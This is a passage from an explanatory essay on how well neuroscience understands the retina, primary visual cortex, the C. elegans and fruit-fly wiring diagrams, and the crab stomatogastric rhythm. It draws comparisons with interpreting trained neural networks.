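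The network also reproduced many effects that experimenters had discovered with artificial stimuli. After a regular series of flashes stops, some ganglion cells fire a burst when the next flash was due. A network trained on photographs did this too, although its training images contained no regular flashes, while a network trained on white noise did not. But the network learned to distinguish an object's movement from movement of the whole scene only when the researchers trained it on films of swimming fish, not when they trained it on photographs. A model can therefore closely match the retina's responses to one set of stimuli and still lack a computation that those stimuli don't require.

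A network that predicts the retina's responses still has to be explained. Maheswaranathan and colleagues used integrated gradients, a method also used to find circuits in language models, to calculate how much each hidden unit's activity contributed to the output. This calculation takes account of both the unit's receptive field and its projective field. It attributed the response to the missing flash to two kinds of OFF unit and one kind of ON unit, with different timing. A simplified model with three pathways reproduced the main features of the effect. The result is a specific hypothesis about real bipolar cells that only experiments on those cells can confirm.

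The network differs from the retina. Its input covers only the last 400 milliseconds, so it can't reproduce slower adaptation. A single unit can excite some units and inhibit others, which retinal cells seldom do. The network also has far fewer types of hidden unit than the retina has types of interneuron, the cells between photoreceptors and ganglion cells. The researchers expect they would need more types if each unit could only excite or only inhibit.

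Other researchers use such networks to choose what to show the retina. *A chromatic feature detector in the retina signals visual context changes* (2024) describes using a network model of mouse ganglion cells to search for the stimulus that would most excite each cell. Olah and colleagues had made images for InceptionV1's neurons in much the same way. The search led to a type of cell that responds to colour contrast, and the researchers could then test it in the real retina.

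### Sixty years of work on direction selectivity

In 1964 and 1965 Barlow, with R. M. Hill and William Levick, described ganglion cells in the rabbit that fire strongly when something moves in one direction (the preferred direction) and hardly at all when it moves in the opposite (null) direction. A map of a cell's receptive field made with stationary spots did not predict the cell's preferred direction. Barlow and Levick lit two neighbouring slits in one order and then the other, and showed that the cells respond so little to motion in the null direction mainly because inhibition spreads sideways and cancels the response. They thought horizontal cells probably carried this inhibition.

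They were broadly right about the inhibition but wrong about the cell. Most of the inhibition comes from starburst amacrine cells, named after the branches that spread out from the cell body in all directions. According to the usual account, each branch releases more of the inhibitory chemical GABA when motion runs outward along it, from the cell body to the tip, than when it runs inward. A ganglion cell that responds best to rightward motion gets most of its inhibition from starburst cells to its right, whose branches have to point left to reach it. Leftward motion runs outward along those branches, so they release a lot of GABA and the ganglion cell stays quiet. Rightward motion runs inward along them, so inhibition is weak and the ganglion cell fires.

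Thomas Euler and colleagues found the directional signals in starburst branches in 2002. They used a two-photon microscope, which can measure activity in a single thin branch with infrared light that hardly affects the photoreceptors. Kevin Briggman and colleagues showed the wiring in 2011. They first identified direction-selective ganglion cells by their responses, then traced their connections through a stack of electron microscope images. *Rapid multi-directed cholinergic transmission in the central nervous system* (2021) reports that about 90% of the large contacts came from starburst cells on the side from which motion in the null direction enters.

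Both of those steps depended mainly on new instruments. Winfried Denk, who worked on both discoveries, helped invent the two-photon microscope in 1990 and the automated electron microscope in 2004. The first step depended more on an idea. Barlow and Levick used ordinary electrodes, but they added a pair of stimuli that could distinguish inhibition in the null direction from extra excitation in the preferred one. In Marr's terms, they had much of the algorithm in 1965, but working out the implementation took another 46 years.

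Researchers have proposed many explanations for why a starburst branch responds more to outward motion. *Analogous Convergence of Sustained and Transient Inputs* (2016) groups them by whether they rely on inhibition or excitation, and by whether they rely on the properties of the branch or the wiring around it. One proposal is that bipolar cells with long-lasting responses connect near the cell body and those with brief responses connect further out. Outward motion would then trigger the longer signals first, and they would overlap with the later, brief ones. *New insights into retinal circuits through EM connectomics* (2023) describes later maps in which different types of bipolar cell connect to the inner and outer parts of the branches.

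Destroying starburst cells or temporarily inactivating them makes ganglion cells less selective for direction, as the usual account predicts. But Hanson, Sethuramanujam and colleagues (*Retinal direction selectivity in the absence of asymmetric starburst amacrine cell responses*, 2019) used genetic changes and light-controlled neurons in mice to remove the branches' preference for outward motion while leaving the cells in place, and the ganglion cells remained almost as selective as before. Starburst cells also release an excitatory chemical, acetylcholine, and Hanson and colleagues traced the remaining selectivity to differences in timing between excitation and inhibition. The retina therefore seems to have two mechanisms that normally work together.

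In 2026 researchers were still working out the details of direction selectivity. *iGABASnFR2 is an improved genetically encoded protein sensor of GABA*, published that March, describes a sensor that detects the expected directional signals, but still calls the account of GABA release a hypothesis. *Unraveling the role of asymmetric excitatory and inhibitory synaptic inputs*, from June, examines how much excitation and inhibition each contribute. Extending the work to primates also took decades. Repeated searches had found no direction-selective cells in primate retinas before *Origins of direction selectivity in the primate retina* (2022) identified some in macaques.

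### The retina against the four standards

Neuroscientists understand parts of the retina very well, but their understanding of the retina as a whole does not yet meet any of the four standards.

Researchers have come closest to understanding the retina in predicting its responses. Models of salamander ganglion cells are nearly as accurate as the data allow for the kinds of image the researchers tested. Much less is known about the rarer cells in primates. Kling and colleagues point out that about 16 less common cell types account for roughly a third of the fibres in the optic nerve, and that few researchers have studied how these cells respond to natural scenes.

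Researchers know much less about what each part of the retina does than about which parts it has. The table of primate ganglion cell types in *Retinal Ganglion Cells*, a 2021 review, gives no function for about half of them. Researchers are still finding new functions in the mouse, too. In November 2026, Han, He and Sun described three groups of mouse ganglion cells that respond best to lines at particular angles (*Distinct cellular mechanisms underlie ON orientation selectivity in the mouse retina*).

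Even a well-established account of a cell's function can be incomplete. Textbooks describe the AII amacrine cell as the link that carries signals from rods towards the ganglion cells in dim light. Kim and colleagues found that it was the most common amacrine cell in their piece of human fovea, which contained the endings of 313 cones but only 24 rods. There it connects with the pathways from the cones, so it probably also has a role in daylight vision. They also found that cones for short wavelengths, which are important for seeing blue, share many more connections with other cones in humans than in the monkeys that researchers usually study. An accurate account of a monkey's retina may therefore be wrong for the human retina.

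Researchers can often disrupt a computation in the retina but can't reliably predict what every change will do. Han and colleagues used a toxin that blocks spikes to abolish one group of cells' preference for particular angles, which helped them trace the preference to inhibition from surrounding cells. In their work on direction selectivity, Hanson and colleagues saw a much smaller effect than the usual account would have predicted. Nobody can yet build a complete working retina from an account of its parts. *Human pluripotent stem cell-derived retinal ganglion cells* (2025) reports that one method of growing ganglion cells in the laboratory produced almost none of the type that senses light directly. That failure mostly reflects how hard it is to control a cell's development, though, and researchers could understand what the retina computes without being able to grow one.

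Short descriptions of the retina exist, but they tend to be either less accurate or harder to connect to real cells. Once Sridhar and colleagues had measured a cell's receptive field and timing, their model needed only four more numbers, but one of these, w, stands for the combined effect of many bipolar cells. Raval, Oaks-Leaf and colleagues (2026), in *Origin and functional impact of early nonlinearities in primate retina*, similarly complain that receptive-field models that go beyond simple filtering are mostly fitted to data and are difficult to interpret in terms of cells and synapses. They instead identified two mechanisms near the start of the primate retina that affect its responses to natural scenes, and propose building these into future models.

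## How much of the primary visual cortex is understood

Most signals from a primate's eye travel through the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), a relay deep in the brain, to the primary visual cortex, or V1. V1 lies at the back of the brain and is the first part of the cortex, the brain's outer sheet, to receive these signals. Neuroscientists have probably studied V1 more closely than any other area of the cortex, but in 2005 two of them estimated that as much as 85% of what it does was still unexplained.

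### What Hubel and Wiesel found

In 1958 Hubel and Wiesel showed cats the small light and dark spots that Kuffler had used on ganglion cells, but the cells in V1 did not respond. *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, recounts how, several hours into recording from one cell, they slid a black dot into their instrument and the cell fired "like a machine gun". The cell was responding to the edge of the glass slide rather than the dot. The edge cast a thin shadow on the retina, which moved across the cell's receptive field as a line at a particular angle.

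In papers of 1959 and 1962, Hubel and Wiesel defined the simple cell by four properties. Its receptive field has separate excitatory and inhibitory regions, the effects of light add up within each region, the two kinds of region oppose each other, and a map of them predicts how the cell will respond to other shapes. They called a cell complex if it failed any part of this definition. A typical complex cell responds to a bar at its preferred angle wherever the bar falls in the receptive field, and whether the bar is lighter or darker than the background. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that a simple cell gets its preferred angle from LGN cells whose receptive fields lie in a row, and that a complex cell combines input from several simple cells.

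They also found that cells in V1 are arranged by the angle they respond to most strongly. This angle was roughly the same for all the cells along an electrode's path when they pushed it straight down from the surface, but changed in small steps when they pushed it in at a slant. They called the vertical groups of cells orientation columns, following Vernon Mountcastle, who had described columns in the part of the cortex that handles touch.

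### The standard model

Later researchers turned these descriptions into equations. For a simple cell they used the linear-nonlinear model, r = f(k·s), with a striped filter k in place of the retina's round one. A common choice for k is a Gabor function:

k(x, y) = exp(−(x² + y²) / 2σ²) · cos(2πx/λ + φ)

The cosine makes stripes, with each light-dark pair λ wide, and φ shifts them sideways. The exponential makes the pattern fade out over a distance set by σ. The x-axis runs across the stripes, so rotating the axes gives a filter for another angle. For f, modellers often square the ReLU of the weighted sum.

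A complex cell needs two such filters, k₁ and k₂, identical except that the stripes of the second are a quarter of a cycle further along:

E = (k₁·s)² + (k₂·s)²

The energy model computes a cell's response by adding the squares of k₁·s and k₂·s. When a grating with the cell's preferred orientation and stripe width slides past, k₁·s follows A·cos θ and k₂·s follows A·sin θ, where θ is the grating's position and A depends on its contrast. The squares always add up to A², so the cell responds equally at every position. Swapping light and dark changes the sign of both terms but not their squares, so the response stays the same.

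The last step, divisive normalisation, divides each cell's response by the activity of its neighbours:

Rᵢ = Eᵢ / (c + ΣEⱼ)

The sum includes the cell itself and the other cells that cover the same part of the image, and c is a constant. With c = 1 and a stimulus that gives one cell E = 9 and the others E = 0, the cell's response is 9/10, or 0.9. Doubling the contrast raises E to 36 but the response only to 36/37, or 0.97, so the cell saturates. If the contrast stays the same and a second grating gives only a neighbouring cell E = 9, the first cell's response falls to 9/19, or 0.47. Real cells also saturate, and their response to one stimulus weakens when a second is added, even if the second has no visible effect on them by itself.

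*Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* (Carandini, Demb and colleagues, 2005) reviews how well the energy model matches experiments. In one test on complex cells, researchers collected the images shown just before each spike and looked for the patterns whose strength varied most unusually among them. For most cells in cats, this gave two striped filters a quarter of a cycle apart, as the model requires. The review notes that this agreement isn't entirely surprising, because the method is well suited to finding squared terms. In monkeys, the test also revealed additional filters, some of which suppressed the cell.

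The arithmetic of normalisation still works, but some of the people who proposed it now think that neurons achieve it through a quite different mechanism. They first attributed it to inhibition between neighbouring cells, and later to synapses from the LGN that weaken with use. This changes what Marr called the implementation but leaves the algorithm the same.

The division into simple and complex cells is also in doubt. Carandini and colleagues point out that the 1962 definition, taken literally, guarantees that simple cells are understood, because any cell whose responses the map fails to predict is classified as complex. Several studies have found a continuous range between the two types, and *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images* (2019) describes many V1 neurons as neither.

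### How Olshausen and Field reached 15%

*How Close Are We to Understanding V1?* (2005), by Bruno Olshausen and David Field, estimates how much of V1 is understood by multiplying the share of its neurons that experimenters had studied adequately by the share of those neurons' responses to natural scenes that models could predict. The slides of an earlier talk by Olshausen, *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, give the figures. Electrodes miss 5–10% of neurons because their spikes are too small to detect, 5–10% because they don't respond to the experimenter's stimuli, and 50–60% because they fire too seldom. Allowing for overlap, Olshausen put the share adequately sampled at 40%, which he considered generous. Models explained 30–40% of the variance in responses, so by this estimate 12–16% of V1 is understood.

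The largest of these figures, 50–60%, is an inference. Calculations of the brain's energy use imply that neurons in primate cortex average about one spike per second, but many published recordings report much higher rates, even when the screen is blank. An experimenter who lowers an electrode until it picks up spikes will naturally stop at the more active cells. If firing rates follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one spike per second, and experimenters overlook every cell below that rate, they will miss 1 − e⁻¹, or 63%, of the cells, and the cells they find will average two spikes per second. The inference therefore depends on a threshold that nobody has measured directly.

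Besides biased sampling, Olshausen and Field identified four other problems. One was that experimenters mostly used spots, bars and gratings as stimuli. These are enough to characterise a linear system, because its response to a combination of stimuli is the sum of its responses to each one. They may not be enough for a non-linear system, and experimenters cannot test every possible image. A patch of only 8 by 8 pixels with 64 shades of grey allows 2³⁸⁴ different images, more than 10¹⁰⁰.

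They also thought that the theories were biased, partly because journals reward a tidy story and researchers tend to show where a theory works, not where it fails. Many researchers assumed that V1 cells signal edges. Olshausen replied that such filters can't even trace the outline of an object in a photograph, and that the harder task is to work out the three-dimensional surfaces that produced the image. Lehky and Sejnowski had raised the same doubt in 1988 with their shading network, whose units looked like edge detectors.

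V1 neurons also depend heavily on one another. Most fibres from the LGN arrive in layer 4, but even there they supply less than 5% of the excitatory connections and account for less than 35% of a neuron's response. In one experiment, a texture placed outside the receptive field reduced the responses of 122 cells by an average of 34%. A model that computes a single cell's response directly from the image leaves out most of these interactions, and experimenters can't test every pattern that could surround a receptive field.

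The fifth problem was that models predicted responses to natural scenes poorly. Olshausen and colleagues showed film clips to anaesthetised cats and compared each cell's firing with the prediction from its receptive field. Most correlations were well below 0.5, meaning the predictions explained less than a quarter of the variance. The predictions missed some bursts of firing, whereas in the LGN a linear model predicts nearly every burst and mostly gets only the size wrong. Olshausen concluded that small corrections would not be enough in V1, and that models would have to include the activity of other cortical neurons.

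### Grounds for more hope

Olshausen was also one of the eight scientists who wrote the review with Carandini, and not all of them agreed with him. They did all accept that the proper test is to predict responses to arbitrary stimuli, including natural ones. They reported that, by this test, standard models captured about 80% of the variance in the retina (for white noise), but only about 35% of the explainable variance in V1 and about 10% in V4, which is further along the visual pathway.

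One argument from the more hopeful researchers was that V1 cells behave roughly as expected even when models predict their responses poorly. When researchers flashed 500 photographs to ferrets, a linear filter predicted the best cell's responses with a correlation of 0.73, and no photograph produced a response wildly different from the prediction. Non-linear effects made responses weaker than predicted without changing what the cell responded to. But these were static images, and Olshausen's worst examples of failed predictions came from films.

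The other argument was that nobody had yet tested the full theory. Researchers had measured adaptation, normalisation and suppression from outside the receptive field separately, mostly with gratings, but no one had combined most of these effects in one model and tested it on natural films. The 35% therefore applied only to a simplified theory. This is a fair objection to treating the remaining 65% as wholly mysterious, although the known effects still had to be combined into a working model.

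They also disagreed about which stimuli to use. Some wanted to fit models with simple stimuli and keep natural scenes for the final test. They cited Hodgkin and Huxley, who worked out the equations of the nerve impulse by holding the cell's voltage fixed rather than imitating its natural inputs. Others thought that experiments with gratings might never reveal the function of cells specialised for analysing scenes.

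*Do We Know What the Early Visual System Computes?*, a 2007 conference poster, objected that the whole debate was rather specialised because it mainly concerned how well responses can be predicted, although the controversy was about what the system computes.

### Deep networks on the same neurons

Explained variance is hard to compare between studies, because neurons respond differently each time they see the same image. If V is the total variance of a cell's responses, N the part that comes from this variability and M the model's mean squared error, then

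share of explainable variance = (V − M) / (V − N)

With V = 10, N = 6 and M = 8, a model explains 20% of the total variance but 50% of the variance that any model could explain. The choice of measure affects the 15% estimate. One of the models used for that estimate predicted about 20% of the total variance, and a related model predicted about 40% of the explainable variance. With the 20% figure, Olshausen and Field's product would have been 8%.

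The fairest comparison is between models tested on the same cells with the same measure. In *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*, Cadena, Denfield and colleagues (2019) recorded from two awake macaques that saw 1,450 photographs, and artificial textures made from them, for 60 milliseconds each. They kept the 166 of 262 neurons for which the image accounted for at least 15% of the total variance in responses.

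| Model | Explainable variance predicted |
|---|---|
| Linear-nonlinear, one filter per neuron | 16.3% |
| Many Gabor filters with energy terms | 45.6% |
| Three-layer network trained on the V1 recordings | 49.8% |
| Fifth layer of a network trained to recognise objects | 51.6% |

The last model used VGG-19, a network already trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Cadena and colleagues kept its weights fixed and learned only how to combine its activities to match each neuron's responses. The first of its 16 main layers did poorly (31%), the fifth did best, and later ones did worse. Since receptive fields in such a network grow from layer to layer, the fifth might have done best only because its fields were the right size. Enlarging or shrinking the images did change which layer did best, but no combination of layer and image size did better than the fifth layer at the original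 size.

These results don't show a jump in understanding since 2005. Filters and energy terms, which researchers had long known about, account for most of the difference between 16% and 52%, and the deep networks add only six points. The 35–40% from 2005 also isn't directly comparable to the 52%, because the earlier figure came from different neurons and from stimuli that imitated a monkey's gaze moving over a scene.

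Models trained only on textures that looked more like noise than like photographs predicted the responses to photographs just as well. This result bears on the dispute about stimuli because it shows that, within this set of images, natural stimuli had no special value for fitting a model. But the set contained no films, and the older models had failed worst on changes over time.

Later groups have worked with more data. *Self-Attention-Based Contextual Modulation Improves Neural System Identification* (2025) used 601 macaque neurons and up to 49,000 images per animal, and found that adding the attention step from transformers to model the influence of surrounding parts of the image improved predictions. *Predicting Single Neuron Responses of the Primary Visual Cortex with Deep Learning* (Deng, Schwendeman and Guan, 2024) describes the model that won a 2022 contest to predict neural responses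 in mice. It did 15–30% better than existing models when predicting across animals.

The highest scores also come from mice. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* (2025) recorded 29,608 V1 neurons in six mice, showed each mouse at least 32,000 images, and modelled the 14,504 neurons that responded reliably. Its networks explained over 70% of the explainable variance with only two layers of filters. Fitting a separate network to each neuron allowed the networks to be even smaller.

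### Surveys of neurons and wiring

The Allen Institute for Brain Science, in Seattle, set out to address biased sampling. Its staff recorded from mice with standard equipment and showed every animal the same stimuli, instead of adjusting the stimuli to suit each cell. *Sharing neurophysiology data from the Allen Brain Observatory* reports recordings from more than 63,000 neurons in six visual areas and four layers of cortex. The mice came from 14 genetically modified lines, most of which restrict the recording to a particular population of cells.

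In 2020, Saskia de Vries and colleagues published the main analysis, which covered nearly 60,000 of these neurons. They grouped the cells by which stimuli produced reliable responses, and the largest group did not respond reliably to any of the gratings, photographs or films. The institute announced that more than 90% of neurons in the mouse's visual cortex don't work the way scientists had thought. This supports Olshausen and Field's suspicion that the textbook cells are a minority.

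The survey's method might explain part of this result. It imaged a fluorescent protein that brightens when a cell fires, and such imaging can miss isolated spikes. *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons recorded with two-photon imaging* compares the imaging data with electrode recordings made at the same institute with the same stimuli. A larger share of neurons responded in the electrode recordings. When researchers simulated how the spikes recorded by electrodes would have appeared in imaging, the gap closed only if they also excluded some neurons, based on how active they were or on signs that other cells' spikes had contaminated the recording. They concluded that the gap more likely comes from electrodes sampling a biased set of cells, or from software attributing several cells' spikes to one cell, than from spikes that imaging missed.

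Mice also differ from the animals on which Hubel and Wiesel built their account. *An Unexpected Dependence of Cortical Depth in Shaping Neural Responsiveness and Selectivity* notes that rodents lack the orderly map of preferred angles common in other species, and reports that responses in mouse V1 change markedly between depths only 50 micrometres apart. Nobody has surveyed a monkey's V1 on this scale, so we can't assume the "more than 90%" figure holds for primates.

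The MICrONS project, whose main results appeared in 2025, also mapped the connections between neurons. Its researchers first imaged the activity of about 75,000 neurons in V1 and three neighbouring areas while a mouse watched films, then cut about a cubic millimetre of the same tissue into thin slices and photographed them with electron microscopes. According to *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, the map contains more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. Software traced most of it. People have corrected only a subset of the neurons, and some of those have thousands of mapped connections.

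Having both activity and wiring data for the same cells lets researchers test ideas they couldn't test with either alone. One of the companion studies found that excitatory neurons connect more often to others that respond to similar things, both within an area and between areas. Neuroscientists had seen this in small samples of V1, and MICrONS shows that it holds much more widely. This is a statistical rule about which neurons connect, and it doesn't explain what any particular group of cells computes.

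### Whether a good predictor explains V1

Cadena and colleagues acknowledge that their best models are complex and "lack a concise intuitive description". They suggest that a concise principle can partly replace such a description: if a network is trained on a task that matters to an animal, one of its intermediate layers will respond much as V1 does. This is an explanation at the level of learning, which Poggio wanted to add to Marr's levels. It suggests why V1 might respond as it does but doesn't explain how V1 produces those responses. The evidence is also weaker than it looks, because the network trained directly on the recordings, with no task, scored within two points of the task-trained one.

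A bank of Gabor filters, a three-layer network and part of an object recogniser work in different ways, but their explained-variance scores lie within six points of each other. We therefore can't tell from those scores which of them, if any, works as V1 does.

*Trading places*, in The Transmitter, uses the Parkinson's drug L-DOPA to illustrate the gap between prediction and explanation. L-DOPA relieves symptoms by raising dopamine, and it can also cause headaches. An algorithm might predict from a patient's headaches that the drug is working, but that prediction would fail if the patient took a painkiller, which would stop the headaches without affecting the benefit. On this view, a causal explanation is a prediction that still holds after an intervention, and scoring models on recordings alone doesn't test predictions under intervention. None of the models in the table has been tested on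 predicting V1's activity after part of it is silenced.

Kar, Kornblith and Fedorenko (2022), in *Interpretability of artificial neural network models in artificial Intelligence vs. neuroscience*, add that explaining a network and using it to explain a brain are separate tasks. An AI researcher wants to know how each part of the network contributes to its output, while a neuroscientist also needs to match those parts to something in the brain, such as an area or a type of connection. Someone could understand VGG-19 completely and still not know what in a monkey's brain corresponds to its third layer.

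Still, a network that stands in for V1 is much easier to experiment on. Cadena and colleagues showed theirs thousands of artificial gratings, which would have taken too long with a live animal, and used its responses to place each cell on the range from simple to complex. The networks' advantage over the Gabor filters was unrelated to where a cell fell on that range or how sharply it was tuned to angle. The filters therefore seem to lack something that most V1 cells share. Normalisation is an obvious candidate, but as of 2019 nobody had turned it into a model that predicted V1's responses to natural images.

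The mouse results suggest that some of the opacity is avoidable, since a network with two small layers performed as well as larger ones. For now, most deep models of V1 replace one system that nobody can explain with another. Such a model is still useful if someone explains it and tests the explanation in an animal, because researchers can inspect every weight and activity in it.

### The estimate with newer figures

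Repeating Olshausen and Field's multiplication with later numbers gives the results below. They are an illustration of how the estimate behaves, not a measurement.

| Figures used | Share of neurons | Explainable variance predicted | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olshausen and Field's original | 40% | 30–40% | 12–16% |
| The same share of neurons, Cadena and colleagues' best model | 40% | 52% | 21% |
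| Macaque neurons that passed the reliability test | 63% | 52% | 33% |
| Mouse neurons that passed the reliability test | 49% | 70% | 34% |

The last two rows overstate how much is understood, because they count only neurons that the equipment picked up. If macaque recordings still reach 40% of the cells and only 63% of those respond reliably, the product is 0.4 × 0.63 × 0.52, or 13%. That is probably too low, because it counts some unresponsive cells twice. Better models now explain more of the neurons' responses, but the estimate still ranges from 13% to 34%, depending mostly on how one counts the neurons that nobody can predict.

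The percentage also omits the orientation columns and any correct but rough account of a cell, and it counts every unsampled neuron as not understood at all, though many may turn out to be ordinary. The newer figures, by contrast, exclude all the variation between repeats of the same image. Some of that variation is noise, but in one experiment cited by Olshausen, ongoing activity in the surrounding cortex could account for 80% of the variance in a single neuron's responses. A model could therefore explain all of the explainable variance without describing that activity at all.

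Even a perfect score would not show what the neurons are for, just as the tuning curve of h2 did not show its role in the XOR network. Models of V1 predict when a cell will fire, but they do not explain what later areas of the cortex do with its spikes.

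## Small organisms with a complete wiring diagram or parts list

The visual cortex is too large for anyone to have listed all its connections, and even the MICrONS map covers only about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's. All the connections in a trained network are known, so a closer comparison is with small systems for which biologists have a similar list of connections or parts. They have wiring diagrams for a worm's nervous system and a fruit fly's brain, know the circuit that produces a rhythm in the crab's stomach, and have built a bacterium with so few genes that they can examine them one at a time.

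### The worm's wiring and its signals

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons, each of which researchers can recognise from one worm to the next. In 1986 John White and colleagues published its wiring diagram, traced from electron microscope images. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) notes that the diagram had a major gap in the nerve cord along the belly, which others had filled by assuming that a few traced neurons were typical of the rest.

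A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect and by how many synapses, but it doesn't reliably show whether a connection excites or inhibits. For example, a map of the XOR network, y = h1 − 2·h2, might record one synapse from h1 and two from h2, without the minus sign. A reader who assumed both connections were excitatory would calculate h1 + 2·h2, which gives 0, 1 and 4 for zero, one and two active inputs, instead of XOR's 0, 1 and 0.

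Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how signals travel between neurons. They genetically modified worms so that light could activate any one neuron, and so that every neuron glowed more brightly when active. In 113 worms, they activated a neuron every 30 seconds and recorded which others responded, covering 23,433 pairs, about two-thirds of all those in the head. Only 1,310 pairs, or 6%, passed a strict test for a reliable response. A large fraction of directly connected pairs passed an equally strict test for having no response.

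They built a simulation from the wiring diagram to see what responses it would have predicted. They set the strength of each connection from synapse counts and inferred its sign from the genes each neuron uses. Pairs of neurons with a large predicted response tended to have larger real ones. But across all pairs, the share of explained variance was negative, meaning that the simulation did worse than assuming the average response for every pair.

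Wrong signs and strengths explain part of the failure. When Randi and colleagues fitted them to the measurements without adding connections, the agreement improved but stayed poor. The diagram is also missing some connections. Neurons release neuropeptides, small chemical messengers that drift through the surrounding fluid and can reach cells to which the sender has no synapse. In mutant worms with a defect in this signalling, responses matched the wiring somewhat better. Activating a neuron called RID, which has only a few weak outgoing synapses, produced strong responses in three types of neuron that stayed quiet in the simulation. In the mutants, these responses shrank or disappeared. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that may communicate only through neuropeptides.

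The experiment had limits. The researchers held the worms still, the genetic changes made the animals sluggish, and the simulation relied on assumptions about timing that could be wrong. But the mismatch doesn't depend on the simulation, because many pairs of neurons joined by synapses had no measurable signal, and RID's signals reached cells with no direct connection to it.

Simulations have done better when researchers used recordings as well as wiring. Randi and colleagues built a simulation from the measured signals, and it predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than models based on anatomy did. In December 2025, *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* described a model of a core set of neurons that control forward and backward movement. Without stimulation, the model settled into a state that favoured forward movement, a bias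 other researchers had also found in the worm's network.

A trained network has none of these gaps. Its list includes the sign and exact strength of every connection, and no signal travels outside the listed connections. Attention weights are a partial exception because they depend on the text, but a researcher can read them while the network runs. A researcher could even calculate the equivalent of Randi and colleagues' atlas exactly. The result would still show only which parts influence which, like the causal pairs in Wang and Kording's 2022 follow-up to the microprocessor study, and someone would have to work out what those influences accomplish.

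### One rhythm from many settings

The stomatogastric ganglion is a cluster of about 30 neurons that drives the muscles of a crab's stomach. It produces two rhythms. In the faster one, the pyloric rhythm, three pacemaker neurons fire in bursts and repeatedly inhibit two other types of neuron, LP and PY, so these fire at different times from the pacemakers (*Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis, respond robustly and differentially to extreme extracellular pH*). A widely used model reduces this circuit to three cells joined by seven inhibitory synapses. When each cell fires also depends on the strengths of its several currents, which are flows of charged particles through its membrane.

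In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated about 20 million versions of the three-cell model, each with a different combination of strengths. Many very different combinations produced the same rhythm. As *Using Multi-Compartment Ensemble Modeling As an Investigative Tool of Spatially Distributed Biophysical Balances* points out, this suggested that healthy animals could differ greatly from each other. Experiments support this, and *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance* (Marder, 2018) reports that many of the quantities that matter to the circuit vary two- to sixfold.

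The result doesn't depend on one model. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) used a more abstract version of the circuit and kept only settings that made the cells fire in the same order with similar timing. Seven of the 15 parameters still varied over more than 94% of their allowed range, although the sample was small. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* describes a more direct way to map the workable settings, in which a trained network estimates which combinations of 31 parameters are consistent with the data.

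Suppose, as a made-up example, that a crab's rhythm is normal exactly when the strengths of two currents, a and b, multiply to 4. One crab has a = 1 and b = 4, and another has a = 4 and b = 1. A biologist who averages them gets a = b = 2.5, which multiply to 6.25, so the "average crab" has an abnormal rhythm even though every measurement was correct. The effect of each current depends on the other, so a biologist who knows only that a = 1 can't tell whether the rhythm is normal. Someone with all of one crab's parameter values could simulate its rhythm, but nobody could infer the values from the rhythm alone, because different combinations can produce the same rhythm.

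A connectome may also leave out what matters most, because it doesn't record the cells' own currents. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) found that the model's rhythm withstands changes to its synapses better than changes to these currents.

Trained networks are easier to study in one way, because a researcher has every parameter of a single individual and never needs to average over several. But the size of a single weight is no more meaningful than the size of a single current. In the XOR network, if we double the weights and bias going into h2 and halve its outgoing weight from −2 to −1, the output stays the same for every input. A researcher who compared only the outgoing weights of the two versions would find a twofold difference that doesn't affect the output. Méloux and colleagues found a more serious difficulty, in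 which a single network with known weights had many competing explanations.

Marder adds that crabs with different settings all cope well with large changes in temperature or acidity. Their differences show only when conditions are extreme enough to make the rhythm "crash". Two trained networks that do equally well on ordinary tests could likewise differ on unusual inputs, as the two XOR networks do when both inputs are 0.5.

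### Predicting function from the fly's wiring

The largest of these wiring diagrams is FlyWire's map of an adult fruit fly's brain. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, first released as a preprint in 2023, describes how the FlyWire team proofread neurons traced in electron microscope images and added computer predictions of where the synapses are and which chemical each neuron releases. The chemical is a good indicator of whether a neuron excites or inhibits other neurons.

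Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned this map into a simulation of about 127,400 neurons. If v is the amount by which a neuron's voltage exceeds its resting level, and g is the input acting on it, then

dv/dt = (g − v) / 20 ms

dg/dt = −g / 5 ms

When a neuron fires, it raises g in each neuron it connects to by 0.275 millivolts per synapse if it is excitatory, or lowers g by the same amount if it is inhibitory. A neuron fires when v reaches 7 millivolts. According to the equations, a resting neuron needs spikes at about 160 excitatory synapses at once, or repeated spikes at fewer synapses, to fire. The 0.275 millivolts per synapse was the model's only free parameter, and the other values came from the map or from earlier work on flies.

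The researchers mostly tested the model on feeding. When they activated its sugar-sensing neurons, a neuron that helps extend the fly's mouthparts fired in every simulation. After they shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only 1 of 100 simulations, so the result depends on the real wiring. They then activated 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and checked whether the mouthparts moved as predicted.

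| | Moved | Did not move |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted to move | 10 | 1 |
| Predicted not to move | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types (95%), but always predicting "no movement" would have been right for 87% of them. The model's positive predictions are more informative, because 10 of the 11 were correct and they identified 10 of the 14 types that do cause movement. Across all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, the model was right 91% of the time, or 84% excluding this experiment.

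Some of the correct predictions were surprising. The model predicted that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e, which researchers had thought attracted flies to food, would inhibit feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from responding to strong sugar. It also predicted that one group of sensory neurons in the circuit for cleaning the antennae would barely excite a key neuron, even though the group makes 78 synapses directly onto it.

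The failures resemble those in the worm. In flies, activating a type of neuron called Phantom triggers feeding, probably by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. The model did not predict this effect because its simulated neurons are silent at rest, so inhibiting one changes nothing. It also did not predict the role of Usnea neurons, which seems to depend on neuropeptides.

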